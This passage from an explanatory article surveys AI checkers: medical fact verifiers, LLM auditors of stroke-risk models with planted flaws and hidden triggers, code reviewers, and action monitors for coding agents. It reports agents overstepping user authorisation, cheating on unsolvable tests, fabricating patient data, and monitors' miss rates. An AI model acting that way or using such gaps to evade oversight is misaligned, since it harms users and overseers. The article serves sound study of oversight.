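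The physicians in the MedVAL test agreed much more closely, probably because many of the texts they read contained planted errors, some of them serious. Errors that were not planted are often a matter of degree. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which evaluators agreed only moderately on an error's type and clinical risk. A hospital has to decide what counts as such an error before it can measure how sensitive a checker is to them.

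VeriFact was also poor at distinguishing "Not Supported" from "Not Addressed". This matters to the doctor acting on the flag, because a claim that contradicts the record needs correcting, while one that the record doesn't mention may be invented or new information from the bedside. The doctors who wrote the original summaries had talked to patients and colleagues and had seen notes that are missing from the database. VeriFact agreed with the clinicians on 79.2% of single claims from those summaries, even with the two negative labels merged. Chung and colleagues expect accuracy to fall in the same way when a doctor adds information from outside the record to an AI draft.

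In the preprint, Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and judged the AI summaries, so it may have been too lenient, because models tend to favour answers like their own. The researchers have since tried other judges. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, released the final dataset, now with 13,070 statements, and verdicts from versions of Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama. Other researchers can use this data to test whether a judge from a different model family catches more of Llama's errors.

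### Checking medical answers against guidelines

Doctors also ask language models general questions, such as which drug suits a condition. Clinical guidelines can often confirm the answer, but a patient's record can't. *Atomic Fact Checking Cuts Medical AI Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a system that splits an answer into single facts, compares each with a database of guidelines and rewrites those it judges false. It also links every fact to the passage used to check it, so a doctor can look up the source.

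Researchers tested the system on questions about prostate cancer, radiotherapy and neurology, and on anonymised cases from tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists plan cancer treatment. It detected up to 80% of the invented statements and improved up to 50% of answers, with the largest gains on the tumour-board cases. These figures are the best results rather than averages, and they don't show how many correct statements the system flagged and rewrote, possibly replacing good advice with bad.

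Even a high detection rate leaves errors in many documents if each document contains several. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* describes an AI agent that questioned simulated patients and often fabricated their statements or test results. A separate module based on Llama 4 blocked 532 of the agent's 728 fabrications, or 73%. The other 196 still affected the diagnosis in 149 of about 214 cases, or 70%. If cases average 3.4 fabrications and the module has a 73% chance of blocking each one, about two-thirds of cases should have at least one left.

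Doctors can now buy this kind of check as a product. MDCalc, a company known for its online medical calculators, launched CrossCover in 2026. *MDCalc CrossCover Verifies Clinical Generative AI* (Yesil, 2026) describes it as a layer between the doctor and the doctor's AI application. CrossCover removes details that could identify the patient from each question, and a feature called CrossCheck compares the answer with established medical evidence. This works even if the AI model is a black box. Yesil gives no error rates and notes that such a filter can be no more reliable than the medical databases it consults.

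A check against guidelines also doesn't test whether the doctor's question describes the patient correctly. Suppose the patient's next doctor has read the faulty summary and asks a chatbot whether someone with atrial fibrillation and multiple sclerosis could switch from warfarin to a newer drug. The chatbot might reasonably say yes, and guidelines might support that answer. But this patient has a severely narrowed mitral valve, for which guidelines recommend warfarin, so the answer would pass the check and still be wrong.

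### Errors in the source and missing information

MedVAL and VeriFact mainly test whether a text matches its source, and they are much less able to tell whether the source is right. Suppose a doctor had made the mistake about multiple sclerosis years earlier, typing the words in full, and colleagues had copied it into later notes. VeriFact would then find plenty of support for the claim, because it treats everything in the record as true. Chung and colleagues point out that an error can survive in old notes even after someone corrects it in newer ones.

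Language models do not reliably catch false statements in clinical text. heise online's *Medical False Statements* reports on a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that put more than 3.4 million queries to 20 models. Some queries contained real discharge letters to which doctors had added false information. The models were especially likely to accept false statements written in professional clinical language, as nearly everything in a medical record is.

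A checker can sometimes recognise a false statement from its own knowledge. In the MedVAL test, the only source for a medication answer was the patient's question, so the checker had to judge the answer from what it already knew. The trained GPT-4o scored higher on this task than on any other, with an F1 of about 70% for the four risk levels. But medical knowledge only helps with general facts, such as the usual dose of a drug, and can't establish whether a particular patient has multiple sclerosis. For that, the checker needs independent evidence, such as the heart scan, and has to look for conflicts within the record instead of stopping at the first note that agrees with the statement.

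A checker that works claim by claim has even more trouble with omissions. VeriFact examines only the statements in a summary, so a summary that left out everything important could get a perfect score. Yet omissions are common. They affected more of GPT-4's emergency summaries than invented information did, and *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) describes both as persistent risks in AI-written summaries.

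MedVAL can notice an omission because it reads the whole source. Missing claims made up 14% of the errors physicians found in its test, compared with 46% for fabricated claims. The published rates for unsafe texts don't separate the two, so it's unclear whether the checkers were worse at finding missing claims than fabricated ones.

Omissions are hard to check partly because a summary is supposed to leave most things out. The AI-written summaries in the VeriFact study had a median length of 164 words, half that of the doctors' versions, and much of what they left out may not have mattered. A checker for omissions therefore needs a way to judge which facts are important, as well as a source to compare the summary with. One option is to reverse VeriFact's procedure by listing the facts that the summary must contain and then looking for each of them in the text. For the patient with the narrowed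 valve, that list would include the date of the next blood test, because doctors need the results to adjust the dose of warfarin. A summary without that date could pass every check of its claims and still put the patient at risk of a serious bleed.

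## Language models that audit a whole prediction model

An auditor is a checker that queries a whole model and looks for patterns in its answers. It can find faults that no single output reveals. For example, if a model underestimates the risk of death for everyone over 80 with a certain type of stroke, a doctor who sees a risk of 27% for one such patient has no reason to suspect that it should be 50%.

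Language models that can write and run code suit auditing, which consists of planning queries, doing calculations and describing the results. The auditor can test the primary model on invented patients, so a hospital can run the audit before giving that model data from any real patients at the hospital.

### Imitating a model with a simpler one

An auditor can describe a complex primary model by building a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. The auditor sends the primary model many inputs, records the outputs and fits a formula to them. A common method is to choose the *g* that minimizes the sum of (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² over all the patients, where *f*(*x*) is the primary model's output for patient *x* and *g*(*x*) is the surrogate's. Because the surrogate is fitted to the primary model's outputs and not to what happened to the patients, a perfect surrogate would repeat all of the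 primary model's mistakes, but the hope is that they are easier to see in a simple formula.

The usual measure of fit is

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² / Σ(*f*(*x*) − *m*)²,

where *m* is the primary model's average output. An *R*² of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than giving every patient the average.

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes global explanation methods, which describe a model as a whole, from local ones, which explain its output for a single case. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a well-known local method. It makes many altered copies of one patient's data, collects the primary model's outputs for them, and fits a simple formula to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original data.

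A local surrogate can be accurate near the patient it was built for and badly wrong elsewhere. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of neural networks trained on simulated patients, but no calculation tool. With the larger networks, Astra sometimes could not do the arithmetic for a full analysis, so it calculated the slope at a single point, a 60-year-old with mid-range laboratory values, and applied that slope to everyone. The slope was correct there, but the resulting formulas contained up to seven effects absent from the simulated data.

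A global surrogate can also mislead even when it fits well overall. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 people who have fallen as at high or low risk of a brain bleed, and an auditor imitates it with the rule "high risk if over 75".

| Patients | Number | Primary model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or younger | 600 | Low risk | Low risk |
| Over 75, not on a blood thinner | 300 | High risk | High risk |
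| Over 75, on a blood thinner | 100 | Low risk | High risk |

The surrogate matches the primary model on 90% of patients but is wrong about every older patient on a blood thinner. The primary model does not rate these patients as high risk, which is a dangerous fault because blood thinners make bleeding more likely. Anyone who read only the surrogate would miss this fault and conclude that the primary model treats all older people as high risk. Nor could they tell from the 90% figure that the mismatches all fall in one group.

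### A blinded test with planted flaws

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested whether a language model would notice faults like this by planting some in models trained on data from real patients. The data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 people in the 1990s and recorded 25 facts about each at the start. Liu and Yang trained four kinds of model to predict each of two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months. The four kinds were a logistic regression, a neural network, gradient-boosted trees and an explainable boosting machine, the last two of which are built from many small steps. Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each of the 8 clean models, which gave them 32 models in total.

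The models express a risk *p* as log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Subtracting 1.0 from the log-odds turns a risk of 50% into 27%. Each flawed copy had one of three flaws:

- An underestimated group: the log-odds were 1.0 too low for patients with a certain combination of features, such as being 80 or older with one type of stroke. These groups contained 6% to 13% of patients.
- A reversed risk factor: for example, older age lowered the predicted risk of death instead of raising it.
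- An implausible step: the log-odds jumped or dropped by 1.0 at an arbitrary point, such as a blood pressure of 179.

GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, for a total of 96 black-box runs. Its only tool ran the code it wrote and returned the primary model's predictions for any patients it invented. In 6 further runs, it audited the two clean neural networks with access to their weights. Each time, it had to return a formula imitating the model, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships. The prompt did not mention planted flaws, but it asked for the same three kinds of problem that the researchers had planted. A program scored the answers by rules fixed before the first run.

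| Planted flaw | Flawed models | Runs in which Astra found it | Models in which a script found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimated group | 8 | 24 of 24 | 8 |
| Reversed risk factor | 8 | 21 of 24 | 8 |
| Implausible step | 8 | 24 of 24 | 8 |

Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. All three misses were on the same model, a logistic regression in which a visuospatial disorder (difficulty judging where things are) lowered the predicted risk of death. This was the smallest of the planted reversals. The three runs on each model always agreed, so repeating the audit found no additional flaws, and the effective sample size is 24 models. The 95% confidence interval is therefore wide, from 80% to 99%.

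The script in the last column was an ordinary program that Liu and Yang wrote for comparison. It found all 24 flaws, but they knew what it had to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors.

### False reports

Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 655 (60%) failed, although Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10% to fail. When they examined the failures afterwards, they found that in 412 cases the reported feature existed but was smaller than the program's threshold. Nearly all of these were small steps in the two kinds of model built from steps. Another 79 reports were true of at least 5% of patients but not of the average patient. The remaining 164, or 15% of the checkable reports, described something the researchers could not find in the model.

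Astra listed an average of 17.3 problems per run on clean models and 10.0 on flawed ones. It listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, so a hospital that rejected any model with a listed problem would have rejected a clean model in each of those runs.

The order of the list is more useful. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 72 runs on flawed models. On clean models, the first problem passed the program's check in 6 of 24 runs. A hospital could act only on a first-listed problem that passes such a check. In this test, that rule would have flagged 94% of the runs on flawed models and 25% of those on clean ones. But three-quarters of the models in the test were flawed. If only 10 of 100 models were flawed, the same rule would flag about 9 of them and 22 or 23 of the clean ones.

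### How well the formulas matched

Astra's formulas had an average *R*² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a standard formula that the researchers fitted. Astra's formulas were also more complex, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42. On average, they differed from the primary model's log-odds by 0.126, or about 3 percentage points for a patient whose risk is 50%. Neural networks were the hardest models to imitate, with an average difference of 0.269.

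A formula can closely match the prediction model and still leave out its flaw. Suppose a surrogate matched the model perfectly except that it left out an underestimated group of 6% of patients. It would be off by 1.0 for those patients and exact for the rest, so its average error would be 0.06, less than half the average error of Astra's formulas. The audit therefore needs the list of problems as well as the formula.

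Access to the weights made little difference. For the two clean neural networks, the average *R*² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. Liu and Yang also found that Astra did equally well with and without the weights in the earlier simulations, once it had a calculating tool. A vendor could therefore allow this kind of audit without disclosing how its product works.

### Unexpected relationships

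The list of unexpected relationships was meant to show whether an audit can uncover new medical knowledge. Astra drew 601 relationships from the clean models, none of them already established, and Liu and Yang tested them on patients who had joined the trial later. Only 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of factors. A conventional statistical search produced 101 relationships, of which 28% held up.

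Liu and Yang then kept only the relationships that also appeared in the original training data. After that, the two methods were about equal, at 33% for Astra and 30% for the statistical search, and most of Astra's successes were also on the statistical search's list. Astra had described the models accurately, but much of what the models had learned beyond the established risk factors was noise.

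### The dispute over explanations

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019), Rudin objects to using surrogates for important decisions at all. If a surrogate matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. A surrogate that matches on 90% of cases gives wrong explanations for the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which explanations are wrong.

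Rudin adds that a surrogate can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica imitated it with a formula that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a formula that uses race can imitate a program that uses only age and criminal record. Rudin recommends models that people can read directly, which she says are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and blood pressure.

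The stroke test supports her on that point. The logistic regressions were at least as good as the other models at identifying which patients would do badly. The one flaw Astra missed was also in a logistic regression, where anyone who could read the formula would have seen a minus sign in front of the term for visuospatial disorder.

But this advice is for whoever chooses the model. A hospital that has bought a black-box product cannot read its formula, and Rudin herself thinks only policy can overcome companies' interest in keeping their models secret. Cinà and colleagues agree that a simple model is preferable where one will do, but reply that every technology can fail and that explanations are still useful to people who know how explanations fail.

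Rudin also warns that a surrogate leaves people with two models to troubleshoot instead of one. Liu and Yang's method partly addresses this concern, because Astra had to state each problem in a form that a program could test on the primary model. The 60% failure rate shows that the test is needed.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) object more specifically to relying on explanations for single patients. According to Cinà and colleagues, they object because users often cannot tell whether an explanation of one case makes sense, and fall back on intuition. For instance, if software highlights the kidney on a scan, the doctor does not know whether it recognised a kidney or reacted to something else in the same place. *To explain or not to explain?* mentions experimental evidence that explanations can make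 wrong predictions harder to recognise.

Cinà and colleagues reply that this criticism applies mainly to images, because a pixel means nothing by itself. If an explanation lists a patient's glucose and body mass index, a doctor can judge whether those are sensible reasons. This helps the doctor catch absurd reasons, but the doctor still cannot tell whether the primary model really used a plausible one.

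*“Just” accuracy?* attributes to London the view that accuracy matters most, since doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. Cinà and colleagues respond that hospitals can have both thorough testing and explanations, and that explanations may reveal biased results for particular groups.

Audits are less disputed. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an article about a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases. Liu and Yang's auditor does this by looking for patterns across many patients.

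### Audits of image classifiers

To audit a model that takes images as input, auditors alter whole images and observe how the output changes. A formula with a term for each input is of little use for such a model, because the inputs are pixels.

In an early example, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five skin-lesion classifiers, including two smartphone apps (*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, 2023). They trained generative models to redraw a photograph in two versions, one that the classifier would label benign and one it would label malignant. Two dermatologists then compared thousands of these pairs and noted the differences, without knowing which version was which.

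Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers, and dermatologists also treat it as a warning sign. But the classifiers also responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and image pinkness. To check the effect of pinkness, the researchers changed the colour of 20,260 images directly. One classifier rated pinker images as more benign and another rated them as more malignant, as the generated pairs had suggested.

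Darker surrounding skin made classifiers more likely to report a malignancy, but the method could not show whether the classifiers were reacting to skin tone or to lighting. The audit also required ten generative models and many hours of dermatologists' time. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a similar approach at Google that also relies on expert reviewers.

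*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, which replaces the experts with a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now old. The user supplies a classifier and some labelled images, and answers questions about where the classifier will be used. Two copies of the language model debate which performance measures to use and which of 22 image alterations to try, such as changes in brightness, blur or zoom. ModelAuditor then tests the classifier on the altered images and writes a report with advice on retraining. An audit takes up to ten minutes and costs about $0.50.

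In one audit, ModelAuditor examined a melanoma classifier that a clinic might use with smartphone photographs. Modest changes in brightness reduced the share of melanomas the classifier found from 59% to 47%. ModelAuditor wrote in its summary that the classifier "would miss every third melanoma" in typical clinic lighting. By ModelAuditor's own measurements, the classifier would miss more than half, and it missed 41% even before the change. As with Astra's lists, someone has to check the auditor's summary against its measurements.

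The classifier did much worse on a set of less tidy photographs from elsewhere, as ModelAuditor had predicted. But those photographs differed in lighting, framing and background all at once, so it is unclear which of the predicted weaknesses caused the drop.

Kuhn and Buettner tested ModelAuditor's advice in their main experiment. They trained four neural networks for each of three tasks, with and without the image alterations it recommended, and tested them on images from other institutions. They also tried AutoAugment, a standard set of alterations developed for ordinary photographs. The figures below are averages over the four networks.

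| Task | Measure | No alterations | AutoAugment | ModelAuditor's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in tissue samples | Balanced accuracy | 86.1% | 92.0% | 93.7% |
| Findings on chest X-rays | AUROC | 74.2% | 77.3% | 77.6% |
| Skin lesions | AUROC | 78.5% | 73.0% | 80.9% |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on samples with cancer and on samples without it. AUROC is the chance that a network gives a higher score to an image with the condition than to one without it.)

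The advice helped in all three tasks, but on chest X-rays it beat AutoAugment by only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points, depending on the network. Its advantage was clearest for skin lesions, where AutoAugment made results worse. A hospital could act on this advice only if it could retrain the classifier, which is usually impossible with a commercial product.

Kuhn and Buettner describe the skin-lesion task as a test of demographic change because the training images came from Vienna and the test images from Australia, but the two clinics also used different equipment and lighting. None of ModelAuditor's 22 alterations changes the patients' ages or how many of them have the disease, so it cannot simulate a population that differs in those ways.

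### What planted flaws can prove

Planting known flaws in a prediction model provides the ground truth that audits otherwise lack, and shows whether the auditor can detect flaws of that kind and size. The flaws in the stroke test were large and the prompt named all three kinds, so the 96% does not apply to small flaws or to kinds that nobody has thought of. A hospital would need a language model mainly for those unforeseen kinds, since Liu and Yang's script was enough for the known ones.

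An audit of much simpler models shows that an auditor can score well on planted flaws and still miss something serious. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained small networks to decide whether a request for a radiotherapy plan needs a physicist's attention. Four written rules define the right decision for every request, so the researchers could find any fault by testing a network on hundreds of thousands of requests. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the rules and each network's weights, but no tools.

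In a pilot with four networks, Opus found the planted flaw every time, so a score based only on planted flaws would have been perfect. But Opus did not report a fault that nobody had planted. The networks wrongly approved 24% to 28% of the requests whose only problem was that they named an organ or other structure missing from the patient's data.

Planted flaws are even less useful for measuring false alarms, because a model without a planted flaw may still have other flaws. Nusrat and Nusrat trained three networks as healthy examples, then used their written rules to find that each made thousands of errors. No such rules exist for predicting death after a stroke, so nobody can say how many of the problems Astra listed for the models without planted flaws needed correcting.

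In the main radiotherapy test, Opus named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. It did worse on the five healthy networks, clearing two without being forced to answer and a third only when forced. It raised a false alarm on the fourth, and its attempted repair made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It never reached a verdict on the fifth. Five networks are too few for a reliable rate, but a hospital about to start using a model most needs to know whether the auditor can recognise a healthy one.

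Someone may also hide a flaw on purpose. Three of the 18 flawed networks had a hidden trigger, a narrow range of one input in which the network ignored a rule. Opus found only one of the three. Nusrat and Nusrat note that people can build triggers that no efficient inspection of the weights would reveal, so a network that passes such an audit may still contain one.

A hospital can still use planted flaws to test an auditor on a product it has bought. Liu and Yang planted flaws by changing their models' predictions, not the models themselves, and this works on any black-box model that gives a numerical risk. The hospital could lower the predicted risk for one group, such as older patients on blood thinners, and see whether the auditor detects the change. If the auditor misses it, its failure to report such a flaw in the unaltered product is little evidence that none exists.

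## Checkers that AI companies run on their own models

Most of the checkers described so far were research projects, but the companies that build language models run checkers routinely. They mainly check code and the actions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Code is well suited to checking because a checker can often run it to see whether it works. Nearly all the published error rates come from the companies that run the checkers.

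### CriticGPT

OpenAI built an early checker of this kind, CriticGPT, in 2024. The company trained ChatGPT partly on ratings from paid contractors, who were likely to overlook more mistakes as its answers became harder to judge. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT as a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and ChatGPT's answer, quotes the doubtful passages and explains what is wrong with each. They trained it on planted errors:

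1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic model missed in at least one of three attempts.
2. The contractors ranked several critiques of the altered code. They knew where the bugs were, so they could easily see which critiques had found them.
3. The researchers trained another model to predict these rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly.

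A version trained without the inserted bugs did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less often about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

For comparison, contractors with a median of five years of Python programming experience reviewed the same kind of code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each piece. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. The second figure is more relevant to real use, but a contractor had already noticed each of those errors, so the test left out the ones that people tend to overlook.

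The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors rerated "flawless" answers without a critique, they lowered the rating that much for only 6%. Part of this difference may be due to the critiques swaying some contractors.

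CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims found more real bugs but also included more invented ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but invented fewer.

### Reviewing every code change

OpenAI's later code reviewer is in daily use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for deployment. CriticGPT saw only a short piece of code, while the new reviewer can search a whole codebase and run programs. With this access, a GPT-5 model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

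The reviewer checks every pull request (a proposed change to the shared code) at OpenAI. By October 2025 it was also checking more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

OpenAI accepted some missed errors in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Its rule for when a comment is worth making can be written as

*P* · *S* − *V* − (1 − *P*) · *F* > 0,

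where *P* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is what a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of verifying the comment and *F* is the extra harm from a false alarm. Rearranging gives the confidence the reviewer needs:

*P* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

Suppose that verifying a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes 10 more. The comment is worth making at about 12% confidence if the bug would take up two hours later, but the reviewer should be at least 60% sure if it would take up only 15 minutes.

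The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on code written by people. These percentages roughly indicate what share of the comments are correct, since an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one.

Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, so they are likely to share errors. Trębacz and colleagues check for this by comparing the two percentages, and conclude from their similarity that oversight has not been meaningfully weakened. But the percentages depend only on comments the reviewer makes, so if it overlooks a bug for the same reason that Codex wrote it, the 46% does not change.

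In a second test, the researchers gave the reviewer code with known bugs and varied how much computation it could use. It found a large share of the serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation that Codex had used to write the code, though it consistently found more of them in code written by people. This test has a similar gap, because the known bugs were ones that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it couldn't count bugs that both reviewers missed.

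### Approving an agent's actions

A coding agent can delete files or send data elsewhere, so checking its actions afterward may be too late. Agents have usually asked the user for permission before each risky step. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an alternative in which a checker approves or blocks its coding agent's actions (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users were approving 97% of permission requests, many of them probably by reflex. In August, the company made the checker the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

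Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the checker reviews. Claude can read files without approval, and it can also edit files in the project folder, because the user can review those edits later. The checker compares most other actions with what the user asked for. In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of the code), and Claude tried to delete branches from a shared server. The checker should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The checker receives the user's messages and Claude's commands, but not Claude's explanations, which might influence its verdict.

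When the checker blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason, and the agent usually finds a safer way to continue. Most false alarms therefore require one more attempt and don't interrupt the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user.

In Anthropic's tests, the checker blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes any that went unnoticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user.

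At these rates, if one in 1,000 checked actions oversteps what the user wants, only about one flag in six is correct. A doctor might stop reading flags that are so often wrong, but an agent can respond to every one.

Anthropic also compared the checker with people. A research company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

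| | Checker blocked the command | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The checker caught 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers caught 13.6%. If the testers had reviewed only what the checker allowed, they would have caught 6 more commands, raising the total to 89.6%. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

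The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Even so, their behavior shows how little protection a routine approval can give. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

An outside test found many more missed errors. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary, reports that auto mode failed to stop 115 (81%) of 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission. Among the types of action that reach the checker, it failed to stop 70%. The test used deliberately ambiguous requests and an older model, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use, but they suggest that the checker is weakest when the user's wishes are unclear.

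OpenAI released a similar checker, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what it can change, and a separate agent reviews its requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative in 4 of those cases and asked the user in the other 3. Under manual approval, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times.

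Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% may include some correct refusals, since users approve requests so readily. It also caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped. Invented cases may be easier to catch than real ones, so this doesn't necessarily make it better than Anthropic's checker, which caught 83% of real cases. Anthropic's checker caught about 94% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside the user's systems. OpenAI warns users not to treat Auto-review as a guarantee of security.

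### Checking in two stages

Running a capable checker on everything takes a lot of computing power, so many companies run a simpler check on all traffic and use the capable one only on what the first check flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on finding objects in images. Their first layer used little computation and quickly rejected most parts of an image that did not contain the object, which left only the ambiguous cases for the layers that needed more.

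If the first check costs *c*₁ per item, the second costs *c*₂, and the first flags a share *q* of the traffic, the average cost per item is

*c*₁ + *q* · *c*₂.

The second check reviews only what the first one flags, so it can remove false alarms but can't recover missed errors. If the first check catches a share *s*₁ of all errors and the second confirms a share *s*₂ of those, the system catches a share *s*₁ · *s*₂, which is never more than *s*₁. Both effects appear in Anthropic's action checker, which first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length about the actions it has flagged.

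| | After the quick check | After both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overstepping actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The second check cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but it also mistakenly cleared about one in nine of the overstepping actions that the first check had caught. Anthropic set the quick first check to flag freely because a flag only leads to a closer look.

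The same design has greatly reduced the computation used by Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block answers that could help someone make weapons such as chemical or biological ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version, published in 2025, added about 23% to the computation needed to run the primary model. It compares an older system with three new ones.

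| System | Added computation, relative to the older system | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate checks of questions and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One checker that reads the question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the third system, the first check cost about a third as much as the second and sent about 10% of the traffic on to it. If the second check costs 1 unit, the formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units per item, less than half the cost of running the second check on everything. Newer models and more efficient software provided the rest of the saving. The first check accounted for about 77% of the cost, so further savings had to come mainly from that check.

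The last system replaces the first check with a probe of the primary model's internal activity. The primary model produces that activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe passed on only about 5.5% of the traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1%, which fits the table, since 3.5% of 23% is 0.8%.

In human testing, the final system had the lowest rate of serious failures of the four, so the saving did not come from accepting more of them. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the version published in 2025, but the older system in their table had a rate of only 0.073%. Most of the fall therefore seems to have come before the two-stage design, and the final system refused slightly more than the two before it.

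The probe also made different mistakes than a separate checker did. On about 7,000 test conversations, its scores correlated less with a separate language model's scores than two such models' scores correlated with each other. Combining the probe with one of these models worked better than combining the two models, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. This supports the idea that checkers share fewer errors when they receive different information. However, a probe can't be used on a black-box model, because it needs access to the model's internals.

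Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point out that a company using agents has to pay for storing records of what they do and for people to review the flags, as well as for computation. They argue that most businesses have not made the engineering investment that two-stage checking requires. They advise monitoring the riskiest uses most closely, so that an agent checking loan applications gets more attention than one summarising meetings.

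### Weaker models that check stronger ones

A checker that runs on a large share of traffic often has to be cheaper, and therefore weaker, than the primary model. OpenAI researchers studied how well such a checker can follow what a stronger agent is doing (Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*). In some of their tasks, misconduct can be established independently of the checker. For example, they gave agents programming tasks that could not be done as specified, so an agent whose program passed the tests must have cheated. The checker had to tell from the record of the agent's work whether it had cheated.

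The researchers scored each checker by multiplying the share of misconduct it detected by the share of proper conduct it left unflagged. Random guessing scores 0.25 on average, and a checker that flags everything scores zero. The score does not depend on how common misconduct is, so it can fairly compare agents that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to how many flags would be correct in practice.

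Weak checkers monitored strong agents better when they could use more computation to reason about each case. They also improved when they could read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. Extra computation helped more when the chain of thought was available. In tests with a stronger checker, GPT-5 Thinking, the chain of thought alone was considerably more informative than the agent's actions and final answer.

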